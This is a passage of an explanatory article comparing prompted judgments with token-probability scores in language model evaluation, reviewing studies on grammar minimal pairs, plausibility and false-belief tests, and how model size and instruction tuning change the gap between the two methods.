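# Prompted judgments and token probabilities: how model size and instruction tuning change the gap between them

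## Two ways to get a judgment from a language model

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. It breaks a passage into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Chatbots produce text by repeatedly picking a likely token, adding it to the passage and predicting again.

People also use these models to judge text. A linguist may want to know whether a model can tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one, and a company may want a model to pick the better of two answers from another model. Two methods are common. In probability-based evaluation, the tester compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the candidate texts. In prompted evaluation, the tester asks the model a question, such as "Which sentence is better?", and scores the answer. The two methods often give different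 scores for the same model, as Hu and Levy (2023) showed at the start of this line of research in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. The difference changes with the model's size and with the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

### Comparing probabilities

A model's next-token probabilities also fix the probability of a whole sentence, which is their product. Products of many small numbers become unwieldy, so testers take logarithms, and the product becomes a sum. For a sentence *s* made of tokens $t_1$ to $t_n$:

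$$\log P(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

This sum is the log probability of the sentence. It is never above zero, and a total closer to zero means a likelier sentence.

Hu and Levy illustrate the method with the opening "The keys to the cabinet". The subject is plural, so the verb should be "are", but the singular noun "cabinet" stands right before the verb and favours "is" in any model that tracks only nearby words. Completing the sentence both ways gives "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". The model passes if

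$$\log P(\text{good}) > \log P(\text{bad})$$

Suppose the model gives the shared opening a log probability of −20. It gives "are" a probability of 0.20 and "is" a probability of 0.02, whose natural logarithms are −1.6 and −3.9. The remaining words add −4.0 after "are" and −4.2 after "is". The totals are −25.6 with "are" and −28.1 with "is", so the model gets this item right. Its accuracy is the share of items it gets right, and guessing would yield 50%.

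Two strings like these, one correct and one incorrect, form a minimal pair if they differ only in the feature being tested. Test designers match the strings because extra tokens and rare words lower a string's probability, so a long correct sentence can easily score below a short wrong one. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of bad matching. A model may well assign more probability to "He went to the store herself" than to "Cordelia went to the store herself", because people write "he" far more often than "Cordelia". The standard English collection of minimal pairs, *BLiMP* (2019), covers 67 types of contrast with 1,000 pairs each.

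### Asking the model

A tester can prompt a model about the same pair of sentences in two ways. A forced-choice prompt shows both sentences and asks the model to choose one. A yes/no prompt shows one sentence and asks whether it is acceptable, so each pair needs two prompts.

| Method | Text the model receives | What the tester compares |
|---|---|---|
| Probability-based | Each sentence on its own, with no question | Log probabilities of the two whole sentences |
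| Forced choice | "Which is the better English sentence? 1) The keys to the cabinet are on the table. 2) The keys to the cabinet is on the table. Answer 1 or 2." | Probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token |
| Yes/no | "Is this an acceptable English sentence? The keys to the cabinet is on the table. Answer Yes or No." | Probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token |

Prompted evaluation can also use token probabilities. The evaluator puts the sentences being tested in the prompt and reads the probabilities of a one-word reply at the position right after it. Alternatively, the evaluator can let the model write its reply and look for the answer there. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that testers mostly read probabilities when evaluating models fresh from pretraining, which lack the question-and-answer format, and mostly read the written reply when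 evaluating assistants.

Many models lean toward one answer position whatever stands there, so careful testers ask each forced-choice question twice and swap the sentences. Let $q_1$ be the prompt with the good sentence first and $q_2$ the prompt with the good sentence second. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, counts a pair as correct when

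$$\log P(\text{"1"} \mid q_1) + \log P(\text{"2"} \mid q_2) > \log P(\text{"2"} \mid q_1) + \log P(\text{"1"} \mid q_2)$$

For yes/no prompts, Pasternak adds the model's score for "Yes" on the good sentence to its score for "No" on the bad one, then compares that sum with the sum for the opposite answers. Hu and Levy mark each answer separately. This is harsher, because a model that leans toward "Yes" then gets the bad sentences wrong.

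These choices can change a score substantially. Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, tested 19 models on 1,444 Ukrainian minimal pairs and asked every question in both orders. Ten models picked the same letter both times on more than 95% of pairs, even though it labelled a different sentence each time. Babarytskyi and colleagues conclude that the prompted score of such a model measures only its preference for a letter. That seems too strong, because their score sums over both orders, so a constant preference for one letter adds equally to both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

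Their own figures for Gemma-3-12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training), show the effect. Before any tuning, this model chose the same sentence in both orders on only 19% of pairs, yet its summed score was 84.6%. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) instead scores each order separately and averages the scores. Under that method, the same answers would score about 60%, because the model would get full marks on the 19%, all of which it got right, and half marks on the rest.

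### From base model to tuned model

Developers build an assistant in stages. They first pretrain a model to predict the next token across a vast body of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which mostly just continues the text it is given. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a very large base model from Meta, continuing the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produces the right name, followed by other politicians, an executive order and scraps of what looks like an encyclopedia page. Tülu 3 405B, a model of the same size that has gone through the later stages, answers in two sentences and stops.

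After pretraining, developers instruction-tune the model by applying the same next-token objective to examples of instructions and good responses, so the model learns to respond to a question by answering it.

Preference training comes next, and it works on whole responses instead of single tokens. In the classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses and developers train a reward model to predict their preferences. Developers then use the reward model's scores to adjust the language model so that it is more likely to produce the kind of response people prefer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse responses. A tuned model is a base model that has gone through instruction tuning, and usually preference training as well.

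Many recent models go through a further stage of reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, developers of reasoning and agent models often skip preference training.

### The gap, and why it can close in two ways

To compare the methods, subtract one accuracy from the other, in percentage points:

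$$\text{gap} = A_{\text{probability}} - A_{\text{prompted}}$$

The gap is positive when probabilities do better and negative when prompting does. When a model grows or goes through tuning, both terms can move, so

$$\Delta\,\text{gap} = \Delta A_{\text{probability}} - \Delta A_{\text{prompted}}$$

A gap can therefore close because the answers to prompts improve or because the probabilities get worse. The Ukrainian study includes a clear example of each, in two small models tested before and after tuning.

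| Model | Probability-based accuracy | Prompted accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, base | 71.7% | 47.5% | +24.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B, tuned | 69.8% | 65.9% | +3.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 68.4% | 52.8% | +15.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, tuned | 57.8% | 52.6% | +5.2 |

For Gemma, the gap shrank by 20.3 points, mostly because prompted accuracy rose by 18.4 points, while probability-based accuracy fell by 1.9. For Llama, it shrank by 10.4 points because probability-based accuracy fell by 10.6, and prompted accuracy did not improve. The last column alone does not show this difference. The prompted figures need some caution, since the tuned Gemma model chose the same sentence in both orders on only 31% of pairs, and the tuned Llama model did so on almost none.

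The gap also depends on the scoring rule. Gemma-3-12B reached 80.1% by probability, so its gap is −4.5 points with the summed score and would be about +20 points if the orders were marked separately. Gaps from studies that score differently are therefore not directly comparable.

Accuracy also doesn't show how often the two methods agree, meaning that they give the same answer on the same item. Let *b* be the share of pairs that a model gets right only by probability and *c* the share it gets right only by prompt. The gap in accuracy is *b* − *c*, but the methods disagree on *b* + *c* of the pairs. For the tuned Gemma-3-4B, *b* was 10.4% and *c* was 6.9%, so the gap was 3.5 points and the methods disagreed on 17.3% of pairs. If *b* and *c* were both 20%, the gap would be zero, but the methods would disagree on 40% of pairs. Some studies measure agreement more finely by correlating the two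 methods' margins of preference across items. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) does this, with the prompted margin averaged over both orders.

### Two expectations

The first expectation is that the gap narrows as models grow and as developers tune them. Hu and Frank take the reasoning from developmental psychology. A young child may fail a test despite having the ability it measures, because the question is confusing or has too many parts to remember. Psychologists call such obstacles task demands. A prompted grammar question has several, because the model has to process the question, compare two sentences and express the result as a "1" or a "2". A direct comparison of probabilities requires none of this. Hu and Frank predicted that task demands would hinder weaker models more, so the gap would shrink with more parameters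 and longer training. Instruction tuning should help for the same reason, since it trains models to answer what the user asked. The Ukrainian results fit this expectation. Every base model chose the same sentence in both orders on fewer than 20% of pairs, and the four most consistent models, at 63% to 76%, were all tuned.

Tuning does not reliably improve every judgment. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their tuned versions on judging whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Simple classifiers could recover the right answer from the models' internal states, but the models' own answers separated the two kinds of text poorly, and on average tuning made those answers worse. When the models instead judged whether statements with and without a negation were true, tuning repaired the answers of several base models that had done badly.

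The second expectation is that preference training will change the token probabilities and so widen the gap between the two measures. A base model's probabilities estimate how likely a text is to occur in human writing. Preference training rewards responses that people like, however common they are, so it should move the probabilities away from that estimate. There is good evidence of such a shift, and it starts before preference training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gave models a target distribution to sample from and measured how far the output probabilities lay from it, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For OLMo-2, an open model with a public checkpoint for each training stage, the distance rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after instruction tuning, 0.411 after preference training, and 0.442 after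 reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. In the number-choice tests in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), tuning also concentrated the probability on fewer numbers in all 15 pairs of base and tuned models.

Neither result establishes how tuning affects accuracy on minimal pairs. The test depends only on which sentence in a pair has the higher total probability, and probabilities can change a lot without changing that order. Babarytskyi and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They compared six base models with their tuned versions, and probability-based accuracy was lower after tuning in five of them, in most cases by about two points.

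Both expectations allow the gap to shrink, so a shrinking gap would not show which is right. They differ on how it shrinks and on how often the two methods agree. If larger and tuned models get better at reporting the preference in their probabilities, the two methods should increasingly give the same answer on the same item. If tuning instead shifts the probabilities, agreement should stall or fall, even if both methods remain fairly accurate.

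The difference matters to anyone who uses a judge model, a language model that grades the output of other models. Many of the strongest models are available only through a commercial interface that does not expose the probability of an arbitrary text, so users can get only the prompted verdict. Tuning seems to improve these verdicts on the whole. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports scores for judges that predicted outcomes for peer-reviewed papers, public comments on proposed rules, and pieces of creative writing. The tuned version of Gemma-3-12B scored 0.10, 0.06 and 0.07 higher than its base version on the three tasks. A smaller Llama model gained 0.06 and 0.05 from tuning on the first two tasks and nothing on the third.

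A user who has access to probabilities might use them to check the model's verdict. The usefulness of that check depends on whether tuning has made the probabilities less reliable and on how often they disagree with the verdict. If grading answers produced the same pattern as judging Ukrainian sentences did for the tuned Gemma-3-4B, switching methods would reverse about 170 of 1,000 verdicts but change overall accuracy by less than four points.

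## Base models from 1 to 70 billion parameters

The expectation that the gap narrows as models grow rests on two early studies. In 2023 Hu and Levy found that token probabilities usually give better scores than prompts, and a year later Hu and Frank found that this advantage is largest in small models. Both studies tested only models from early 2024 or before. Later sections test whether their findings still hold for newer models and for instruction-tuned ones.

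### Six models and four tests

Three of Hu and Levy's six models were versions of Flan-T5, an open model family from Google, with 80 million, 780 million and 3 billion parameters. The other three came from OpenAI, which then let outsiders read token probabilities but began to withdraw that access the same year. The first, text-curie-001, was a GPT-3 model and essentially a plain text predictor. OpenAI had given text-davinci-002 further supervised training, and text-davinci-003 both supervised training and reinforcement learning.

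In Hu and Levy's first test, models predicted the last word of a sentence, using 384 simple factual sentences and 222 passages from March 2023 news stories, which were too recent to be in the models' training data. In the second test, the model had to pick the likelier of two final words, such as "arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the". The last two tests covered grammar and used the same 735 minimal pairs of sentences. One asked a yes/no question about each sentence, and the other showed both sentences and made the model choose between them.

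Hu and Levy scored every test by probability and with three prompts, which differed in how much text stood between the sentence under test and the place where the model answers. For word prediction, the simplest prompt asked what word was most likely to come next and then gave the unfinished sentence, so the model could answer by continuing it. The most complex prompt gave the unfinished sentence first, then the question, then the word "Answer". A model that handled these questions perfectly would give the next word the same probability with or without them.

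Across the four tests, measuring token probabilities directly nearly always gave the best scores. Among the few exceptions, the smallest Flan-T5 predicted last words best when prompted with an instruction, and the two davinci models did relatively well with the most complex prompt when choosing between two words. Every model that scored above chance on the grammar prompts did better when the prompt presented both sentences together than when it presented them one at a time.

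Hu and Levy also measured how well the direct and prompted margins correlated across items. The correlation was strongest for word prediction with the simplest prompt. It weakened as the prompt put more text before the answer, and again as the task moved from predicting a word to judging whole sentences. Asking a model about grammar therefore measured something different from comparing probabilities, and the difference was more than random noise. Linguists had asked GPT-3 and ChatGPT about the grammar of sentences and concluded from the answers that the models lacked basic knowledge of language. Hu and Levy's results meant that bad answers to such questions could not establish this.

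Comparing the six models could not establish whether size or tuning was responsible for the gap. The Flan-T5 models differ only in size, but all three are instruction-tuned and the largest has just 3 billion parameters. Text-davinci-002 differs from text-curie-001 in both size and training, and text-davinci-003 adds reinforcement learning to a model that is already tuned. The Google and OpenAI models also differ in a third way, because Flan-T5 learned to fill gaps in a text instead of continuing it. To score a sentence with Flan-T5, Hu and Levy hid each word in turn and added up the log probabilities of the hidden words, which differs slightly from the sum used for the other models.

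### Thirteen base models

Hu and Frank tested only base models, so instruction tuning was not a factor in their comparison. The 13 open models came from five families: five sizes of Pythia from 1 to 12 billion parameters, Llama-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion, OLMo at 1 and 7 billion, Gemma at 2 and 7 billion, and Mistral at 7 billion.

Task demands can hide what someone knows. At six to nine months, infants look toward an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so anyone who tested them by speech would conclude that they knew no words. Task demands differ from general difficulty. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, while putting the same sums in a story also requires reading.

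Hu and Frank tested their prediction with two contrasts, each comparing methods that measure the same ability but place different demands on the model. If the prediction was wrong, a weak model might do equally badly under both methods.

In the first contrast, the model either writes its own answer or the tester compares the probabilities it gives to a fixed list of answers. Hu and Frank call the comparison "forced choice", although the model never sees the list, as it would in a forced-choice prompt. They expected writing the answer to be harder, because a model can rank the right answer above the wrong ones and still give it such a low probability that it never writes it. The second contrast is between asking the model for a judgment and comparing probabilities.

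| Test | Method with fewer demands | Method with more demands | Interaction of size and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a pattern of digits | Compare listed answers | Write the answer | z = 2.63, p = 0.009 |
| Resist a tempting wrong answer | Compare correct and tempting answers | Write the answer | Not significant |
| Predict the last word of a passage | Probability of the word after the passage | Probability of the word after a question about the passage | t = 7.65, p = 0.005 |
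| Choose the grammatical sentence | Compare sentence probabilities | Answer "1" or "2" | z = 1.995, p = 0.046 |

The last column comes from a mixed-effects regression, a model that estimates an overall trend while letting each family deviate from it. For the three tests with right and wrong answers, let *p* be the chance of a correct answer, *S* the model's size, and *M* equal 1 for the method with more demands and 0 for the other. Leaving out the terms for the families, the regression is

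$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S + \beta_2 M + \beta_3 (S \times M)$$

The coefficient $\beta_1$ measures how much size helps under the easier method, and $\beta_2$ measures how much worse models do under the harder one. The hypothesis concerns the interaction, $\beta_3$. If $\beta_3$ is zero, size helps both methods equally and the gap is the same at every size. If it is positive, size helps the harder method more and the gap shrinks as models grow. Hu and Frank found a significant interaction in three of the four tests.

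The three results differ in strength. In the grammar test, the z of 1.995 is barely above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. The seven Pythia and OLMo models, out of 13 in total, stayed close to chance when prompted, and neither family improved with size. Mistral came in only one size, so the evidence that the grammar gap shrinks with size within a family comes from two Gemma models and three Llama-2 models, only one of which has more than 13 billion parameters.

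Hu and Frank suggest that Pythia behaved differently because it was trained on about 207 billion tokens, roughly a tenth of the amount used for the others. That does not explain OLMo, whose 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, more than Llama-2 was.

The word-prediction result has a much larger test statistic, but a t of 7.65 would normally come with a p-value far below 0.005. Together, the two numbers imply only about three degrees of freedom. The test therefore had few independent comparisons, presumably because there were only five model families, however many passages each model read.

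The test with no significant interaction used trick questions such as "A chair and a coat cost $13 together. The chair costs $10 more than the coat. How much is the coat?" The tempting answer is $3 and the correct one is $1.50. Larger models strongly preferred the tempting answers, so size did not help as it did elsewhere. Small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the tempting one, but they gave much more probability to odd answers that were neither. Comparing only those two answers therefore gave small models credit for a preference that had little to do with solving the problem.

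### One model during training

Models can become more capable through longer training as well as larger size. Hu and Frank tested OLMo 7B on the digit patterns and on word prediction at ten points during its training. Because all ten snapshots come from one model, differences in architecture or training data between model families cannot explain the trend.

For word prediction, the direct score rose quickly and then levelled off at a high value. The prompted score kept climbing more steadily, so the gap narrowed. For the digit patterns, accuracy rose faster at first when the tester compared listed answers than when the model wrote its own. The interaction between training time and method was significant for both digits (z = 2.64) and words (t = 24.4).

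The direct score levels off early, as expected, since training optimizes next-word prediction. The continued rise in the prompted score is more informative, because that score could also have levelled off, at a lower value. However, these results come from one model, and Hu and Frank left out the grammar test because the finished OLMo 7B did poorly on it when prompted, so the checkpoints don't show whether longer training improves a model's answers to questions about grammar.

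### Ceilings and log odds

Hu and Frank did not measure the gap between accuracies in percentage points. They converted each accuracy *A* to log odds first and then subtracted:

$$\text{log odds}(A) = \ln\frac{A}{1-A}$$

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the gap between prompted judgments and token probabilities has to shrink as both approach that limit, even if asking the question hurts the model's performance as much as before. Log odds have no upper limit, so they spread out the differences between high accuracies.

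Suppose a small model scores 90% by probability and 70% when prompted, and a larger one scores 97% and 92%.

| Model | Probability-based | Prompted | Gap in points | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 90% | 70% | 20 | 1.35 |
| Larger | 97% | 92% | 5 | 1.03 |
| Larger, with the smaller model's handicap | 97% | 89.3% | 7.7 | 1.35 |

The gap falls by three quarters in points but by less than a quarter in log odds. The last row shows what the larger model would have scored if asking it for a judgment had lowered its log odds by as much as it lowered the smaller model's. The gap would still have dropped from 20 points to 7.7, so the ceiling accounts for 12.3 of the 15 points, and only the remaining 2.7 reflect the larger model's better handling of the question.

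An accuracy of exactly 0% or 100% has infinite log odds, which is why one Pythia model is missing from one of Hu and Frank's plots. More importantly, log odds may not be the right scale. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, discussed the problem of choosing a scale for memory experiments in which one group seems to forget faster than another. The conclusion depends on how the amount of information in memory translates into the chance of a correct response, which researchers usually do not know. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, a more recent paper, extends the warning to yes-or-no outcomes and to scales with floors and ceilings.

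*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the point with driving. On a 100-kilometre trip, driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed is 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it is 60 km/h.

The same thing happens with the invented scores above. A user who cares how often a judge makes mistakes might measure items per error. The smaller model averages 10 items per error by probability and 3.3 when prompted, a gap of 6.7. The larger model averages 33.3 and 12.5, a gap of 20.8, which is about three times as large.

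None of this makes Hu and Frank's result wrong. On the three tests with right and wrong answers, it is a claim about log odds. It rules out the kind of ceiling effect shown in the last row of the table, but not every other way of stretching the scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues explain that only a crossover is immune to this problem. If probabilities do better in small models and prompting does better in large ones, no rescaling can undo the reversal. Later studies found such a reversal in larger models.

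### Explanation or label

Explaining poor performance by task demands can easily become circular, because it explains nothing if poor performance is the only evidence that a method is demanding. Hu and Frank partly avoid this by calling a method less demanding if it is close to what the model does in training or if it narrows the range of possible answers. Both criteria can be applied before seeing any scores. Their prediction about size could also have turned out false. Pasternak found that prompted accuracy generally rises with size in three newer model families too, and says an extra task built into the question would predict this.

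The criteria have not always predicted which method would score higher. Hu and Frank discuss a study by West and colleagues in which models did better at writing answers than at choosing among them, the reverse of the expected order. Hu and Frank suggest that the wrong options in that study were deliberately hard to rule out. Hu and Levy found another reversal when they used text-davinci-003 to compare Chinese sentences. The model scored 60% by probability and 80% with each of the three prompts. They suggest that the extra Chinese text in the prompt may have helped a model trained mainly for English. Both suggestions are plausible, but they came after the results, and an account can fit almost any result if the demands can be reassigned afterwards.

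The Chinese result raises a further difficulty. Any extra demands that prompting adds can only lower its score. If prompting beats probabilities, then either the probability comparison has demands of its own or the two methods test different things.

There is good evidence that token probabilities depend on more than a model's knowledge of grammar. Babarytskyi and colleagues tested the Ukrainian vocative, the form of a name used to address someone. The seven multilingual base models preferred the correct form in only 1% to 27% of pairs, although all of them scored at least 90% on subject–verb agreement. Vocative forms are slightly longer in tokens than the ordinary forms of the same names, which lowers their total log probability. When the researchers divided each total by the number of tokens, average vocative accuracy across all 19 models rose from 15.3% to 32.3%. Word length therefore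 explains part of the failure, but the corrected score is still far below chance, so most of the failure seems to be a real preference for the wrong form.

Some researchers reject the idea that a model has abilities its behaviour doesn't show. Hu and Levy discuss the linguist Roni Katzir's view that a model's behaviour is its competence. A person given more time may catch a grammatical slip, but a model runs the same fixed computation on a given input, so extra time changes nothing. Hu and Levy reply that the model's competence may lie in the probabilities it gives to sentences, while its answers to questions are only its performance. They point out that models can correct errors when the prompt includes worked examples or when they reason before answering, which suggests that they already had the relevant information.

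This reply seems right, but it does not show that the probabilities and the answers draw on the same knowledge. A model could have separate abilities to produce grammatical text and to judge it, with the second developing later. The gap would then shrink with size as Hu and Frank observed, even if task demands masked nothing. Accuracy cannot distinguish these two accounts, but item-by-item agreement between the probabilities and the answers can help.

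*Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Xiaoyang Hu and Lewis, 2024) gives a more direct explanation by isolating one task demand and measuring it. It uses a memory test in which the model reads a sequence and has to say whether each item matches the one two or three places back. GPT-3.5 did worse as the distance grew, and an earlier study took this as a sign of limited working memory, much like a human's. Hu and Lewis ran the test on open models of varying ability and found that the poor scores came at least partly from models misunderstanding the task or losing track of it.

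For grammar questions, the main such demand is probably having to ignore the position of the answers. Under Hu and Frank's scoring, a model that always answers "1" gets 50%, whatever it knows about grammar, which may be why Pythia and OLMo stayed near chance. In the Ukrainian study, larger base models were still poor at ignoring position. Base Gemma-3 chose the same sentence in both orders for 1% of pairs at 1 billion parameters and only 19% at 12 billion, while the tuned 4-billion version did so for 67%.

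## The same 7-billion-parameter models before and after tuning: judging plausibility

Hu and Levy's models differed in both size and training, and Hu and Frank tested no tuned models. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, tested the base and tuned versions of three open 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral, Falcon and MPT. The two versions of each model are the same size, so any difference between them comes from the tuning.

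Their test concerns plausibility instead of grammar. "The laptop bought the teacher" is grammatical but describes something that doesn't happen, so a model that ranks it below "The teacher bought the laptop" must have learned something about the world. The test has about 2,000 sentences in matched pairs. Some pairs contrast a possible event with an impossible one, as in the laptop example. Others swap two people, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". The rest change the object, as in "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The pairs that swap people are the hardest, because both sentences contain the same words and either event could happen. When people rated the sentences from 1 to 7, the plausible sentence had the higher average in 95% of these pairs and in 99% to 100% of the others.

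Kauf and colleagues compared the log probabilities of the two sentences in each pair. They also wrote four prompts: a forced choice between the two sentences, a plain yes/no question, a yes/no question that first defines plausibility, and a request to rate a sentence from 1 to 7.

### Mistral

On the nanny pairs, tuning moved nearly all of Mistral's scores.

| Method | Chance level | Base | Tuned |
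|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence probabilities | 50% | 82% | 73% |
| Forced choice | 50% | 63% | 84% |
| Yes/no with definition | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 50% | 46% | 61% |
| Plain yes/no, both answers right | 25% | 14% | 46% |

With the forced-choice prompt, the gap was 82 − 63 = +19 points before tuning and 73 − 84 = −11 after it. The change breaks down as

$$\Delta\,\text{gap} = (73 - 82) - (84 - 63) = -9 - 21 = -30$$

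Of the 30-point change, 9 points come from worse probabilities and 21 from better prompted answers, so both expectations about tuning held in the same model. Prompting's 11-point lead in the tuned model is about three times its standard error, if the two scores are treated as independent. Tuning also reversed which method scores higher, and no change of scale can remove that reversal.

However, the crossover appears with only one of the four prompts. With the yes/no question that defines plausibility, the model's answers stayed at chance, and the gap shrank from +32 to +23 points entirely because the probabilities got worse. With the rating prompt, the gap shrank from +36 to +12 points, and the probabilities still did better than the prompted judgments.

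On the plain yes/no question, a pair counts as correct only if the model says "Yes" to the plausible sentence and "No" to the other. A model that gives the same answer to everything scores zero, which probably explains why the base model fell below chance. The tuned model got both answers right in 46% of pairs. Even if it got one answer right in every remaining pair, it would have judged only 73% of the individual sentences correctly, no better than the score from its probabilities.

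Yes/no questions may also be a poor fit for these sentences. Kauf and colleagues define a sentence as completely plausible if the situation commonly occurs and completely implausible if it never does. A boy tutoring a nanny falls between the two, so neither "Yes" nor "No" is clearly right. The forced choice and the comparison of probabilities avoid this problem because both only require ranking one event above another.

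Smaller changes of wording mattered less. On the actor pairs, Kauf and colleagues got roughly the same results whether the prompt said "plausible", "makes sense" or "likely", and whether replies were free or restricted to the permitted answers.

### Falcon and MPT

Falcon's and MPT's answers stayed at chance under all four prompts, before and after tuning. Yet the models gave the plausible sentence a higher probability in 71% to 97% of pairs, so testing only their answers would wrongly suggest that they cannot tell plausible events from implausible ones. Mistral may have gained so much from tuning because its base version could already do the forced-choice task a little.

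Tuning changed the probability scores much less than Mistral's nanny pairs suggest.

| Pairs | Mistral, base → tuned | Falcon, base → tuned | MPT, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanny and boy | 82% → 73% (p < 0.01) | 79% → 74% | 71% → 71% |
| Teacher and laptop | 95% → 93% | 97% → 94% (p < 0.05) | 93% → 93% |
| Award and battle | 91% → 93% (p < 0.05) | 92% → 91% | 93% → 93% |

Only the three changes with a p-value are statistically significant, and one of them is an improvement. Even if tuning had no effect, nine independent tests at the 0.05 level would produce at least one false positive about 37% of the time. Mistral's nine-point fall is therefore the only change that is both large and reasonably certain. An earlier version of the study, *Comparing Plausibility Estimates in Base and Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models* (2024), concluded that tuned models had worse probability-based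 performance. The later version concluded that tuning generally does not change these scores but sometimes lowers them, which fits the table better.

Much of the loss came from sentences in the active voice. Kauf and colleagues also tested passive versions of the nanny and laptop sentences, such as "The boy was tutored by the nanny". In a regression across all three models, base versions had an advantage of 0.36 on active sentences, but the adjustment for passive ones was −0.37, which left almost no advantage there. Tuning seems to have changed how the models' probabilities respond to the form of a sentence rather than erased knowledge about nannies, because losing that knowledge should have lowered performance on the passive sentences too.

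A second experiment was a better test of how tuning affected Falcon's and MPT's answers. "The girl had a little beak" is odd on its own but sensible after "The girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween". Kauf and colleagues gave the models 100 sets of such sentences, with and without context. They compared human judgments with both the log probability of the key word ("beak") and the models' answers to "Does this sentence make sense?" The table shows how similar each model's pattern was to the human one, where 1 means identical.

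| Model | Probabilities, base → tuned | Prompted, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.41 → 0.40 | 0.06 → 0.30 |
| Falcon | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.04 → 0.22 |
| MPT | 0.50 → 0.48 | −0.05 → 0.13 |

Tuning brought the answers of all three models closer to people's but left their probabilities about the same. Before tuning, most of the models had simply favoured one answer. The probabilities still matched people's judgments better than the answers did in every case. The individual values may be unreliable, since one is negative on a scale that should start at zero.

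Tuning can also improve how well probabilities rank replies to a user. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, compared pairs of preferred and rejected replies by their average log probability per token. Tuned Qwen2.5 models ranked the preferred reply higher more often than their base versions did.

### Testing tuned models in their own format

Tuned models learn from conversations in which special markers show where each message begins and ends. Replicate's *mistralai/mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1*, the hosting service's page for one tuned Mistral model, tells users to put such markers around their prompts to benefit from the tuning. The prompts that Kauf and colleagues list have no markers. This may have handicapped the tuned models, which could explain why Falcon and MPT answered at chance and perhaps why Mistral's probabilities got worse.

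In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) measured the size of such a handicap on a different task. In a false-belief test, the reader has to keep track of what a character wrongly believes. In one story, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is away. The passage ends "David thinks the wine is in the", and the right continuation is "garage". In other versions the character sees the move, so the new location is right. The test has 192 passages, made from 12 scenarios with 16 versions each.

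Trott and colleagues ran 41 open models from five families on plain text and compared the log probabilities of the two locations for each passage. The models averaged 56.4% accuracy and the best reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. In a regression on size, amount of training text and tuning, only size predicted accuracy, which rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters.

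Trott and colleagues then re-tested the 21 tuned models, each in its own chat format. The passage now ended with a question, "Where does David think the wine is?", and the model's reply began "David thinks the wine is in the". They again compared the probabilities of the two locations at that point. Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, a small but statistically significant gain (p = 0.03). The best models did not improve, and the highest score still came from plain text.

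A loss of under three points is far too small to explain why Falcon and MPT answered at chance when their probabilities were right in at least 71% of pairs. But the re-test only measured the probability of a location in each format. It did not include prompts that require a reply of "1" or "2", or "Yes" or "No", and models that need the chat format to recognise an instruction could lose much more on those. The study therefore answers the objection better for probability scores than for prompted judgments.

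Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, ran 17 open models on the same 192 passages and compared base and tuned versions, again using the probabilities of the two locations. Unlike Trott and colleagues, they found that tuning helped overall, with a gain of 0.33 in log odds, enough to lift an accuracy of 60% to about 68%. The effect varied, though. In the largest OLMo-2 model, with 32 billion parameters, tuning clearly lowered accuracy on the passages where the character sees the move.

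Their results also weaken Kauf and colleagues' contrast between brittle prompts and robust probabilities, because a small change of wording moved a probability score by 71 percentage points. Some passages end with where the character "thinks" the object is, and others with where the character "goes to get" it. When the character had seen the move, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model at the end of pretraining chose the right location in 90% of the "goes to get" passages but only 19% of the "thinks" passages. Writers often use "thinks" for beliefs that turn out to be wrong, and the verb seems to push the model toward the old location whatever the story says.

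A larger study tests prompting more fairly. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) tested 95 open models, including base and tuned versions of Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B, on 88,910 multiple-choice questions. They used each model's chat format where one existed. For the probability score, they had another model turn every answer option into a statement, such as "The type of water formation formed by clouds is" followed by the option. They then picked the statement with the highest average log probability per token.

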